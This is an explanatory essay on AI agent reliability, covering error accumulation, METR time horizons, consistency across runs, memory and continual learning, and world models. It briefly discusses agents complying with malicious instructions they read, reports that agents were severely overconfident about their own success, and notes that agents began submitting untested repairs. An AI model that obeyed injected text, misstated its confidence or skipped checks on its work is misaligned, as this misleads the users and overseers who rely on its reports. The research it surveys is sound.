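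Greater capability may help a model handle unfamiliar inputs more than it helps the model resist deliberately misleading ones. To solve a new game, a model has to discover how the game works, and greater capability helps with that. A malicious instruction is often easy to understand, but the model may comply anyway because its training has left it too willing to do what a piece of text asks. The problem is then the model's tendency to comply, and better reasoning could even make it more useful to the attacker. Better reasoning should help against attacks that depend on confusing the model, and this may explain some of the improvement since 2023.

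On present evidence, progress on unfamiliar problems has not reliably made agents harder to mislead. The 2025 competition is the best support for this because it compared many agents under the same attacks, but a repeat with models from late 2026 could overturn the conclusion. Until someone publishes a repeat, a company whose agent reads email from strangers should judge the agent by how well it resists attempts to mislead it, not by its ARC-AGI-3 score.

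## Inconsistent results and errors over long tasks

An agent that gets 99% of individual steps right will finish only about 37% of 100-step tasks (0.99^100), if the steps are independent and all of them have to succeed. To finish 80% of such tasks, it would have to get about 99.8% of steps right, and to finish 99% of them, about 99.99%. The gap is smaller over short tasks. With five steps, an agent that is right 99% of the time finishes 95% of tasks, and one that is right 99.8% of the time finishes 99%.

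The calculation assumes that one error ruins the task. People also make mistakes on long jobs, but they often notice and repair them, and Lenat and Marcus wanted a general system to do the same. If an agent repaired four errors in five, its failure rate per step would drop from 1% to 0.2%, and its chance of finishing 100 steps would rise from 37% to 82%. It could do tasks five times as long with the same success rate. Its success rate would still fall as tasks got longer, to about 14% at 1,000 steps.

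An agent can also check its work at the end and start again if it has failed. With three independent attempts at the 100-step task and a perfect check after each, it would succeed 75% of the time, even if each step were no more reliable. This suits programming, where an agent can test its code and discard a bad version, but not tasks with steps that can't be undone, such as sending an email.

Attempts at repair can also introduce errors. Suppose the agent that repairs four errors in five also spoils one correct step in 200 by trying to fix it. Its chance of finishing 100 steps falls from 82% to 50%. The benefit people expect from general intelligence therefore depends on whether a system can tell its errors from its correct work.

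### How METR measures a time horizon

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures how an agent's success declines as tasks get longer. Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the method with 170 tasks in software engineering, cybersecurity, machine learning and general reasoning. People with relevant skills first do the tasks, and the time they need becomes each task's length. The agent then attempts the same tasks, and software scores the results. Finally, METR fits a logistic (S-shaped) curve that gives the agent's chance of success *p* on a task of length *t*:

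*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × log₂(*h*/*t*)))

Here *h* is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time, and β is how steeply success declines as tasks get longer. Each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of failure (failures per success) by e^β. In METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), the average β is roughly 0.6, so each doubling makes the odds of failure about 1.8 times as high. At that slope, the agent reaches 80% success only on tasks a fifth as long as its 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found about the same ratio across the models they tested.

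A horizon of one hour means that the agent succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person an hour, however long the agent itself takes.

The length also depends heavily on the kind of task. In a note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) reports that horizons for mathematics are fairly similar to those for software, but horizons for operating a computer by looking at its screen are 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because models perceive images poorly. Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that even the software tasks are unrealistic, because very few penalize mistakes and none involves working with or against another agent. The lack of penalties matters most for error accumulation, because an agent that can make mistakes without consequence has more chances to recover than it would in many real jobs.

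### The newest horizons and the limits of the test

In January 2026, METR enlarged the suite to 228 tasks and removed some that were confusing or easy to cheat on (METR, 2026). Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 320 minutes on the new suite, with a confidence interval from 170 to 729. The choice of tasks made a large difference for some models. The same GPT-5 model had a horizon of 138 minutes on the old suite and 214 on the new one.

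Later models approached the limit of what METR can measure reliably. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours. Understanding AI gives the interval as 5 to 66 hours and quotes METR's David Rein, who stressed how noisy the measurement was. Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added in May 2026, had a horizon of at least 16 hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

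The warning follows from METR's method. Locating the task length at which an agent fails half the time requires many tasks that the agent fails, and few of these were left for the strongest models. Only 31 of the 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those and estimated the rest. The older suite also had few mid-length tasks. *How to game the METR plot* counts just 14 tasks of between one and four hours, the range in which the leading models' horizons lay during 2025.

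Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) introduced METR's newest task suite on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. It adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities have continued to grow exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that require judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

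These weaknesses affect how well an agent can correct its errors. A programming agent can find many of its mistakes by running the code, but an agent choosing a research question has no such test and must judge for itself whether the choice was good.

### The half-life model

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, proposed a simple explanation for METR's results. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggested that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, where the minutes are those a person would need. Its success rate then declines like the radioactivity of a sample, and the 50% horizon is its half-life:

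*p* = 2^(−*t*/*h*)

Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. This is why an agent that can do a day's work can't simply do it twice to complete a two-day task.

The model also gives the horizon for any other success rate. The 80% horizon is ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or 0.322, times the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about 1/70 of the 50% horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best AI model in METR's original study, had horizons of 59 minutes at 50% and 15 minutes at 80%. The ratio of 0.25 was close enough to the predicted 0.322, given how noisy the data were.

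We would expect a constant failure rate if a task consisted of many steps and failing any one of them meant failing the task. Ord took the data's fit to this pattern as indirect evidence that the agents of early 2025 were poor at recovering from their mistakes. People seemed to do better. They succeeded at about half of the 1.5-hour tasks and more than 20% of the 12-hour tasks, where a constant failure rate would give 6%. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting earlier errors, but he also pointed out that the data mixed people of different ability. If weaker participants fail mostly on the shorter tasks, the successes on longer tasks come mainly from stronger ones, and the group's failure rate appears to fall even if each person's is constant.

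### Why the 80% horizon can be so short

Claude Opus 4.5 did not fit the half-life model because it failed on short tasks more often than the model would predict from its performance on long ones. On METR's older suite, its 50% horizon was 289 minutes. Under the model, its 80% horizon should then have been about 93 minutes, but METR estimated 27. In a review of its modelling, METR (2026) suggested that 80% horizons should perhaps be about 20% longer and could not rule out 50% longer, but even a 50% increase would raise the estimate only to about 40 minutes.

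Hamilton (2026) examined this pattern across METR's models with a Weibull curve, a standard tool for risks that change over time. In terms of the 50% horizon it is

*p* = 2^(−(*t*/*h*)^κ).

If κ is 1, the failure rate is constant and the curve is the same as Ord's. If κ is below 1, the longer an agent goes without failing, the less likely it is to fail in the next minute. Hamilton found a κ below 1 for every model. Leading models were between 0.6 and 0.9, and people were at about 0.37, so people's failure rate fell faster. These findings persuaded Ord to give up the constant rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026).

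The choice of curve makes a large difference away from the 50% mark. The table compares three curves for an agent with a 50% horizon of 289 minutes.

| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Success on tasks four times as long as the 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | 93 minutes | 4 minutes | 6% |
| METR's logistic curve, β = 0.6 | 58 minutes | 1.4 minutes | 23% |
| Weibull curve, κ = 0.6 | 44 minutes | 15 seconds | 20% |

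A falling failure rate helps with very long tasks but makes near-certainty on short ones harder to reach. None of the three curves gives 27 minutes, which would require a κ of about 0.48, closer to the human figure. Ord had expected Opus 4.5 to have a human-like κ and was puzzled when Hamilton's estimate was close to those for other agents. He thought the cause might be noise, since there is little data on any single model.

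Uneven ability could produce Hamilton's result even if agents don't repair their errors as they go. An agent that lacks a skill needed for a quarter of tasks at every length, and makes no errors on the rest, would succeed 75% of the time at every length. Its 50% horizon would be unlimited and it would have no 80% horizon, even though it never repaired an error. A wide gap between the two horizons may therefore mean that a model lacks particular skills.

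The scale may account for some of the gap. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. He found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for AI systems, though difficulty did rise steadily outside that range. Opus 4.5's 80% horizon lies near the upper end of that range. If an agent's success rate is about 80% throughout the range, a change of a few percentage points could move its 80% horizon from half an hour to a few minutes. The 27-minute figure is therefore weak evidence about Opus 4.5 in particular. The evidence that the failure rate falls during a task is stronger, because Hamilton found this fall in every model.

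### Running the same task again

METR's curves combine many tasks, so they don't show whether an agent always fails certain tasks or fails at random. To find out, researchers have to run each task several times. Rabanser and colleagues did this with 165 research tasks from GAIA and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. They used only the τ-bench tasks that earlier researchers had verified, because 24 of the original 50 contained errors.

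Their example of inconsistency is an agent that receives the same refund request five times under the same policy, approves it three times and refuses it twice. Its consistency is 0.04 on their scale from 0 to 1. An agent can also be capable of a task without being reliable at it. If it has a 60% chance of success on each run, it has a 99% chance of solving the task at least once in five attempts, but only an 8% chance of solving it all five times. In the tests, agents often solved a task on some runs and failed it on others.

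Users can switch off the deliberate randomness in some AI models' choice of words. Rabanser and colleagues did so wherever they could, but the results still varied between runs. Possible reasons include rounding in the arithmetic and the load on the provider's servers. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action on each run but in a different order. How much computation they used also varied widely, particularly on the GAIA benchmark.

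When the researchers made tools fail with a probability of 20%, most models retried or found another way, and their accuracy hardly fell. The agents also coped when a database returned its fields in a different order. But several models did much worse on GAIA when the researchers reworded the instructions. A failed tool usually returns an error message, but an agent that has misread a request gets no such signal. On an open-ended task, it may follow the wrong line of research to the end.

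After each agent finished, the researchers also asked how confident it was that it had succeeded. On τ-bench, every agent was severely overconfident. For most models, excluding the tasks with the lowest stated confidence improved the success rate no more than excluding tasks at random. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better. The argument for general intelligence requires agents to use their own confidence to decide which tasks to redo, and these agents could not have done so. An agent that can run a real test of its work depends less on that confidence.

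### Random errors and systematic errors

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether models that fail do so in the same way each time. They split a model's error into two parts, using a standard formula from statistics:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the part of a model's error that stays the same from run to run, and variance is the part that changes. A model that chooses the same wrong answer on every run has high bias and no variance. The researchers call the share of total error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". It is 0 if all the error is systematic and 1 if all of it is random.

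Researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models, generally with at least 30 runs per question. The tests included science questions, programming tasks and questions about how a model would behave in situations relevant to safety. On all of these tests, errors became more random as models reasoned for longer or took more actions.

Harder questions tend to require more reasoning, so difficulty might have explained this. To check, the researchers split runs of the same question at the median length and compared the two groups. The longer runs were more incoherent, although both groups were about equally accurate. This makes difficulty an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't show that long reasoning causes the randomness. A run that has already gone wrong may go on for longer.

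Larger Qwen3 models were more accurate on both easy and hard questions, but their remaining errors became more systematic on easy questions and more random on the hardest ones. The second trend was noisy, and the largest model had only 32 billion weights. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small networks to imitate a program that searches step by step for the lowest point of a mathematical function. Making the networks larger reduced bias much faster than variance, meaning that they learned the objective sooner than they learned to pursue it consistently over many steps.

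A model can become more incoherent without becoming less reliable. Suppose its squared bias falls from 0.30 to 0.05 and its variance from 0.10 to 0.05. Its total error drops from 0.40 to 0.10, but its incoherence, the share of that error due to variance, doubles from 25% to 50%. Users will then find its mistakes harder to anticipate, even though its total error is lower.

Random errors are also easier to reduce. The researchers averaged up to 32 of o4-mini's answers to each science question, and the variance fell in proportion to the number of answers while the bias stayed the same. A developer can do this with any model, general or narrow, though it takes more computation. Averaging works for questions with a fixed set of answers, but not for actions such as bank transfers, which an agent can't repeat and average. Hägele and colleagues expect other kinds of error correction to help too.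 They found that a larger reasoning budget made most models slightly more coherent, perhaps because it left room to go back and fix mistakes.

These results are compatible with Hamilton's, although they seem to conflict. Hamilton measured how often agents fail per minute of task, and Hägele and colleagues measured how much of the error is random. Failures can become rarer as a task goes on while a growing share of them is random.

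### Is reliability late, or does it lag for good?

Reliability may be improving as fast as capability, but with a delay. In METR's original study, the 50% horizon doubled every 212 days and the 80% horizon every 213. If the 80% horizon is a fifth as long as the 50% horizon and grows at the same rate, it reaches any given length 2.3 doublings later. That is about ten months at METR's January estimate of one doubling every 131 days for models since 2023. Kwa and colleagues also attribute some of the growth in horizons to agents becoming more reliable and more aware of how a task is going.

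The opposing view is that something in how current systems work keeps them unreliable. Hamilton found that more powerful models failed less often overall, but that κ did not correlate with model size. Developers had made models less likely to fail at every stage of a task, but had not given them the human pattern, in which the failure rate falls faster as the task goes on. Rabanser and colleagues found low consistency even in the newest models they tested, after two years of rapid gains in accuracy.

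The two views differ less on time horizons than they seem to. If the overall failure rate halves and κ stays the same, every horizon grows by the same factor, including the 99% horizon. The 99% horizon would remain about 70 times shorter than the 50% horizon under a constant failure rate, and more than a thousand times shorter with a κ of 0.6, but it would still double every few months. If horizons double every 131 days, the 99% horizon would reach a given length about 2.2 years after the 50% horizon under a constant failure rate, and about 3.7 years after it with a κ of 0.6.

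No one has enough data to check this at a 99% success rate. Hamilton found that the logistic and Weibull curves fit METR's results about equally well, but Ord calculates that the fitted Weibull curve gives a 99% horizon one-twentieth as long as the logistic curve does. Hamilton estimates that to tell the curves apart, METR would need more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks of the kind that agents almost always complete.

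The low consistency scores are also inconclusive, because an agent's consistency falls before it rises as the agent goes from usually failing to usually succeeding. An agent that succeeds on 10% of runs of every task has a consistency of 0.64. At 50% its consistency is zero, and at 90% it is 0.64 again. Some of the flat trend could therefore come from models partway through that improvement, in which case consistency should rise once they approach 100% success. In reply to a related objection, Rabanser and colleagues say that developers keep taking on harder tasks, so most agents will be well short of 100% on the work that matters at the time.

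Evidence from real work favours the slower view. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam compares forecasts based on METR's chart with data that OpenAI and Google have released on how their own staff use AI. He finds that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than those forecasts implied, and he attributes the gap to the messiness of real tasks. This finding covers only four months, and he had little or no comparable data from Anthropic. Still, it agrees with METR's own result that models do better at coding than at tasks that call for judgement. Reliability seems to be rising quickly where an agent can check its work automatically, but there is much less sign of this elsewhere.

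### How reliable an agent has to be

A 50% success rate can be useful if checking is quick. Suppose a task takes a person two hours, and checking the agent's work takes 15 minutes. If the agent succeeds half the time, the person spends 15 minutes checking and, on average, another 60 minutes redoing failures, which saves 45 minutes. The agent saves time whenever its success rate is higher than the checking time divided by the time the task would take a person, which is 12.5% in this case. If checking takes 100 minutes, as it might for a long legal argument with many sources, the agent has to succeed more than 83% of the time. Both thresholds assume that the person catches every failure.

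When nobody checks an agent's work, the acceptable error rate depends on the number of cases and how serious an error would be. An agent that decides 10,000 refunds a month with 99% accuracy gets 100 wrong. A shop might accept that if the amounts are small and customers can appeal, but a hospital could not accept the same rate for doses of a dangerous drug. Rabanser and colleagues cite an even stricter standard from aviation, the US regulator's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. A test of a few hundred tasks could not come close to establishing that level of reliability.

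Consistency is not always desirable. A person brainstorming product names wants different answers each time, and an agent that explores several routes to a solution may cope better with an obstacle. Rabanser and colleagues therefore recommend setting requirements for each use.

A company that needs a very reliable agent also has to show that it has one. To be 95% confident that an agent succeeds at least 99.9% of the time, it would need about 3,000 independent runs without a failure, on tasks like those the agent will do in practice. It should also repeat the tests periodically, because the databases, tools and documents the agent uses will change.

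## Learning from experience and understanding the physical world

An accountant tells a chatbot that her firm's financial year starts in April, and it corrects its quarterly table. A week later, in a new conversation, it starts the year in January again. Her correction was stored only in the first conversation's context window. It did not change the model's weights, and the software around the model had not saved it. Hendrycks and colleagues call this condition "amnesia" and gave GPT-5 a score of zero for long-term memory storage.

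Developers do change the weights eventually. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) describes providers updating their deployed models centrally every few weeks or months, rather than after each interaction. *TFGN* (2026), a paper on training without forgetting, describes these updates at the leading laboratories as training runs on the order of a trillion tokens. The accountant's remark might be twenty tokens long, so it would probably have no noticeable effect even if the developer included it. On this description, no frontier model in general use updates its weights from each user's corrections as they arrive. According to *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), products such as Claude Cowork and Codex instead keep what they learn in memories and skill files in the harness.

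### Memory outside the weights

The simplest substitute for lasting memory is a longer context window, which lets the harness include more of the earlier conversations. This takes much more computation, because in the standard design the network compares each token with every earlier one. Ten times as much text needs about a hundred times as many comparisons. Hendrycks and colleagues add that a very full window can overload the model's attention.

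The harness can also save old conversations in a database and retrieve the passages that seem relevant, but choosing the right ones is difficult. If the accountant asks about third-quarter sales, a search for similar text may return last year's sales report and miss her remark about April.

Written notes take less space, but the agent has to decide what to write down before it knows what will matter. GPT-6 Astra scored much lower on ARC-AGI-3 when it could keep only its own notes, which suggests that notes can leave out a lot of important information.

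A small trained adapter comes closest to changing the model itself. One grid of weights in a mid-sized model might be 4,096 by 4,096, or about 16.8 million numbers. A low-rank adapter leaves these unchanged and adds the product of two thin grids, for example 4,096 by 32 and 32 by 4,096. Training adjusts only the 262,144 numbers in the thin grids, about 1.6% as many as in the full grid. A developer could keep a separate adapter for each customer and remove any that caused problems, but training one requires computation and some measure of which answers were good.

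Hendrycks and colleagues regard long context and retrieval as workarounds for a missing ability. They argue that retrieval only finds facts in a database, while a system that learned from experience would have a private store that it kept revising. They are more favourable to adapters and suggest that an adapter that continually adjusted could serve as a real long-term memory.

The accountant has no reason to care where the chatbot stores her correction, as long as the chatbot applies it. The objection to workarounds therefore matters most if they can't do things that a lasting memory would do.

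### How much agents gain from experience

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tests this with sequences of related tasks in six fields, including software, disease forecasting and poker. In one sequence, an agent answers 40 questions about a database of product reviews whose labels are deliberately obscure. Prices are in cents for electronics and in dollars for everything else, which the instructions don't mention. The agent may run up to 15 exploratory queries per question and scores higher if it uses fewer. Halfway through, the tables are renamed, so some of what the agent has learned becomes wrong.

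A strong model could do well on such tasks without learning anything. To separate the two, the researchers also ran each system with its memory wiped before every task, and calculated

gain = (score with memory − score without) / (maximum score − score without).

A system that scores 40 out of 100 without memory and 55 with it has gained 15 of a possible 60 points, or 25%. The best system tested, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its whole history left in the context window, had a gain of almost exactly 25%.

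| Method | Gain with Claude Sonnet 4.6 (%) | Gain with GPT-5.4 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Whole history in the context window | 25.4 | 20.1 |
| The developer's own coding agent, which condenses old material | 23.9 | 14.6 |
| Automatic extraction and retrieval of memories (Mem0) | – | 20.2 |
| Notes that the model maintains | 18.2 | 7.8 |
| A playbook updated after each task (ACE) | – | 8.6 |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that plain context works better than dedicated memory systems. It did outperform notes and playbooks, but Mem0 did as well as plain context when both used the same model, and the margins of error are wide (plus or minus 9 points for GPT-5.4 with its whole history). A stronger model did not clearly learn more. Claude Opus 4.7's gain was 19.5%, lower than the cheaper Sonnet's, though their margins of error overlap.

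Agents often formed a wrong belief early and kept it even after feedback that their answers were wrong, and memory modules preserved outdated beliefs. Almost nothing improved in the disease studies, apparently because chance correlations misled the agents. These agents sometimes picked up new errors from experience, whereas advocates of AGI as a remedy expect a general system to learn from its mistakes.

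*Continual Learning Exam* uses longer assignments. More than 50 professionals wrote 120 tasks, each a ladder of five pieces of work for the same role, and an agent has to pass one level to unlock the next. The best system, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 47.7% of the levels and finished 23.3% of the ladders, even with feedback and a second try at each failed level. These figures understate how well the agent did on the levels it reached. An agent with a constant 76% chance of passing each level it reached would pass about 47% of all levels and finish about 25% of the ladders. The figures also don't separate what the agent learned along the way from the skill it started with. Feedback and a second try raised the share of levels passed by a median of only 5.3 percentage points across 17 systems.

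### Why new training erases old skills

Retraining a model on each correction can destroy its old skills, a problem that researchers first described in 1989 and call catastrophic forgetting. *TFGN* gives examples from current language models. After training on Chinese text, a model answered English prompts with Chinese characters, and after training on JavaScript, it answered mathematics questions with JavaScript.

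Forgetting occurs because every skill uses the same weights. A network with one weight, *w*, might do an old task best at *w* = 1 and a new task best at *w* = 3. Training on the new task alone minimises (*w* − 3)², which moves the weight to 3 and ruins the old skill. *Teaching AI to learn*, an article from the AI news site Transformer, contrasts this with the brain, where the hippocampus stores new memories quickly in patterns that hardly overlap, while the neocortex changes slowly.

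IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory* sorts the remedies into three families. One of them, regularisation, limits how far training can move the weights that matter to earlier tasks. The best-known version, DeepMind's elastic weight consolidation from 2017, amounts in the one-weight example to minimising

(*w* − 3)² + *F*(*w* − 1)²

where *F* is the weight's importance to the old task. The minimum is at *w* = (3 + *F*)/(1 + *F*). If *F* is 1, the weight stops at 2, halfway between the tasks. If *F* is 9, it stops at 1.2, which protects the old skill and leaves the new one barely learned. A real network has billions of weights, so a new task may find some that the old ones hardly use.

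Replay mixes old examples into the new training. Privacy rules or storage costs may prevent the developer from keeping those examples, but a model can also generate its own. The remaining methods add new weights for each task and freeze the existing ones. This protects old skills, but the system keeps growing and has to select the right weights for each request.

Scale alone may not help models learn from experience. *CLaaS* (2026), which presents a system for updating a model from feedback while it is in use, cites earlier work that found forgetting was worse in larger language models.

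### Updating the weights, the context or both

Researchers usually measure forgetting as the change in a model's accuracy on a task between when it finished learning that task and the end of all training. A model that reached 70% and ended at 45% has a score of −25 points. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) used this measure to compare eight methods on Qwen3-8B, a small open model. The model learned to use software tools, then to answer questions about company finances, and then about biology.

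The worst forgetting came from a method that rewrote the model's instructions after each stage and left its weights unchanged. Its large gain on finance almost vanished once it had rewritten the instructions for biology. Only a form of self-distillation ended at or above its starting accuracy on all three tasks. It uses a copy of the model from the previous stage to pull the new version towards its earlier answers.

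The same pull became a problem when the facts changed. The researchers used monthly snapshots of Wikipedia to test whether a model would replace outdated facts and leave the rest alone. Self-distillation struggled to do this, a fault they call "catastrophic memorizing". Reinforcement learning replaced facts more readily but was sensitive to errors in the reward signal. A system that learns for years would have to give up outdated beliefs while keeping most of the others.

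*Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026) compared memory in the context window with memory in the weights. Qwen3.5-9B worked through sequences of related tasks and was scored on each task before it could learn from it. In the first method, the agent kept records of its earlier successes in its context window. The second used reinforcement learning to train an adapter. The agent made 16 attempts at a task, and training made the actions in above-average attempts more likely. If four attempts succeeded, the average reward was 0.25, so each success counted as +0.75 and each failure as −0.25.

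| Tasks | No learning (%) | Weights only (%) | Context only (%) | Both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing a software library | 13.4 | 21.8 | 33.4 | 37.6 |
| Managing files through apps | 57.7 | 61.3 | 78.2 | 74.5 |
| Measuring in a simulated laboratory | 15.6 | 31.8 | 53.2 | 58.1 |
| Repairing database queries | 28.5 | 33.1 | 32.7 | 36.3 |
| **Average** | **28.8** | **37.0** | **49.4** | **51.6** |

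Context gave most of the benefit. Adding weight updates raised the average by only another 2.2 points, which could be chance, although weight updates also raised the average under three other rules for choosing which records to keep. A second way of training the weights lowered the average to 27.1%, below that of an agent that learned nothing.

Experience also made the agents less careful. With records of earlier work in view, they stopped looking up things they had already found, which saved time. But on the database tasks they increasingly submitted repairs without running any queries to test them, and they made more wrong submissions as well as more right ones. Reinforcement learning brought much of the checking back. These results come from a small model on sequences of 21 to 44 tasks, which are short enough for a context window to do well. Over months of work, the advantage might shift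 from context towards weight updates. Which works better can also depend on the task. Mirtaheri and colleagues cite an experiment in which weight updates beat context on an adversarial test of following instructions.

Other researchers are changing how weight updates work. Google's Nested Learning updates different parts of a network at different speeds, so that some adapt to the immediate context while the deepest hardly change. Gabe Goodhart of IBM told IBM's writers that the results suggest spreading updates over several timescales reduces forgetting, though they do not solve it. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, a November 2026 preprint, an open model with 27 billion weights inspected its graded answers and edited its own weights without any training. It became 6.6 points more accurate on problems it had not seen. In one family of models, only the largest could do this,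 while the smaller ones made no edit or damaged themselves. This suggests that the ability may come with scale, although one successful repair is still some way short of accumulating experience over years.

### Learning to drive in 20 hours

People also learn from far less experience than machines do. Yann LeCun's favourite example is driving. When he disputed Elon Musk's claim in November 2026 that superintelligence had arrived, he pointed out that most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours of practice, while no car yet has level 5 autonomy, the ability to drive itself in all conditions. He added that robots cannot do what an eight-year-old does without training (El Cronista, 2026).

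The comparison overstates the teenager's advantage in two ways. By 17 a person has spent roughly 93,000 waking hours seeing, moving and watching traffic, so the 20 hours of lessons build on much earlier learning. Level 5 is also a higher standard than a new driver meets, since few people would expect a teenager with 20 hours of practice to cope with black ice in an unfamiliar city. Short of Level 5, Waymo's taxis carry passengers in parts of several American cities with nobody at the wheel.

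LeCun can accept the point about earlier learning because it is close to his own explanation. The teenager already knows that a child may follow a ball into the road and that a heavy car takes longer to stop, so he or she has to learn only the controls and the rules. On this view, machines need so much driving data because they lack that general understanding of the physical world.

The gap in efficiency extends beyond driving. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel estimates that language models learn about a millionth as efficiently in training as a person does. The figure is rough, but there is wide agreement that the gap is large. Inefficient training may not matter if the model then learns quickly from the few examples in its context window, because a developer pays for training once and spreads the cost over billions of conversations.

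Patel also offers an explanation for slow progress outside mathematics and code. Reinforcement learning needs tasks that have checkable results and that agents can easily repeat many times. A developer can have a thousand agents try to fix identical copies of a software project, but Amazon would block a thousand agents from practising purchases on its real website. Copies of popular websites solve the problem, but people have to build them by hand. The same reasoning applies even more strongly to robots, because a robot that drops a glass cannot restore it and try again, and a thousand attempts at once need a thousand robots.

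### What a world model predicts

LeCun's proposed solution is a world model, an internal model that predicts how an environment changes, including in response to actions. It takes a description of the present situation, *s*, and an action, *a*, and outputs a prediction of the next situation. Training compares the prediction with what actually happened, *s*′, and adjusts the weights to reduce the difference:

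error = ‖prediction(*s*, *a*) − *s*′‖²

A model can learn to predict what will happen next in a situation or after an action without anyone labeling the data, because the recording includes what happened next. Text prediction also relies on this. LeCun prefers models that predict a compressed description of a scene to ones that predict every pixel, since a driver doesn't need to know exactly how each leaf on a tree will move.

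A robot with a good world model can plan by predicting the results of many possible sequences of actions and carrying out the one predicted to end nearest its goal. Even five possible actions at each of ten steps give almost ten million sequences, too many to try, so planning programs test a sample and refine the best. Goldfeder and colleagues expect such models to let a system do new tasks without practice, because the same knowledge of how objects move is useful for many goals. McCarthy found similar knowledge missing in MYCIN and hoped to write it down, whereas LeCun wants a network to learn it from observation.

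A world model is still subject to distribution shift, as when a robot practises for millions of steps and then meets different lighting or a lighter object than it expected. Ying Wang at New York University, working with LeCun and two other colleagues, developed a world model that adjusts to such mismatches while it plans, according to NYU CDS's *Ying Wang introduces world model that keeps learning after training* (2026). Their work suggests that even a world model needs some form of continual learning when conditions differ from those it practised in.

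It is an open question whether language models already contain world models of some kind. GPT-6 Astra worked out the ARC-AGI-3 games well enough to play them more efficiently than most people, which requires a model of the environment by any ordinary standard. But unlike a road, those games are small and predictable, and they change only when the player acts.

### Four diagnoses of what is missing

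The developers of the largest models are betting mainly on more scale and reinforcement learning. According to Patel, they expect a model trained on millions of checkable tasks in thousands of environments to acquire general skills, such as making progress for weeks despite mistakes and ambiguity. The model would then learn so well within its context window that its weights would not need to change. If an employee takes six months to become useful, a long enough window could hold six months of experience.

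The rapid rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores and time horizons supports the bet, since both came from models with fixed weights. The weaker results on tasks that require judgement count against it, because those results are the hardest to check automatically. The six-month window is also a long way off. If a day's work fills a window of 500,000 tokens, 125 working days would need 62.5 million tokens. The standard design would then make more than 15,000 times as many comparisons, so the bet depends on designs that need less computation, several of which exist.

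A rival diagnosis is that continual learning is what AI systems are missing. Patel called its absence a "huge huge problem" in 2025, and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, agreed with him, according to Transformer. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, said the problem might be easier than it seems, and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfactory solution in 2026. The 2026 tests support the diagnosis, since they show that agents still learn much less from experience than they could. But they do not show that the solution has to involve updating a model's weights, and in the most direct comparison, putting the experience in the model's context worked better.

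LeCun argues that systems trained mainly on text lack an adequate model of the physical world. His best evidence comes from driving and robotics, but data is scarcest and repeated trials are most expensive in these fields, so proponents of scaling can attribute the same failures to too little training rather than the wrong kind of model. It would support LeCun's view if a world model let a robot learn an unfamiliar household job from a few minutes of practice and a language model with the same data couldn't. Failure at physical tasks also counts against AGI only under some definitions. The definition by Hendrycks and colleagues, for example, excludes physical skills.

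Gary Marcus thinks that neural networks need to work together with explicit symbols and rules, an approach known as neurosymbolic AI. He and Lenat therefore proposed joining a language model to a reasoning system like Cyc. An agent that writes and runs a program to do its arithmetic is a modest hybrid of this kind. Astra's notation for the ARC-AGI-3 games impressed Marcus because it also combined a neural network with symbols. But Astra produced the notation itself, without a hand-built reasoning system, so supporters of scaling can also cite the result for their view, arguing that a large enough network will develop symbols when a task requires them.

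The four diagnoses are compatible in principle. Wang's robot planner combines a world model with continual learning, and most coding agents combine a network trained at scale with symbolic tools. The main disagreement is whether today's methods will produce the missing abilities if developers keep scaling them up. The answer affects what a buyer can expect from the next model, because developers are already scaling up these methods, while the other approaches are mostly not in products yet.

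### Whether memory and tools are enough

Some of this argument assumes that a machine has to learn as people do, an assumption Burnell and colleagues do not make. Their framework tests a system together with its tools and measures what it can accomplish, regardless of how. They point out that the human brain also consists of modules. If a model with a database and a notes file remembers every correction and applies it at the right time, it should get credit for memory and learning under their tests, whether or not its weights change.

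The reply is currently stronger in principle than in practice, because the best memory system in the tests by Asawa and colleagues captured only a quarter of the available improvement. The tests included no model newer than April 2026, and better models may write and search notes better. The agents' tendency to keep their early beliefs would also be a problem, perhaps a worse one, for a system that learned in its weights.

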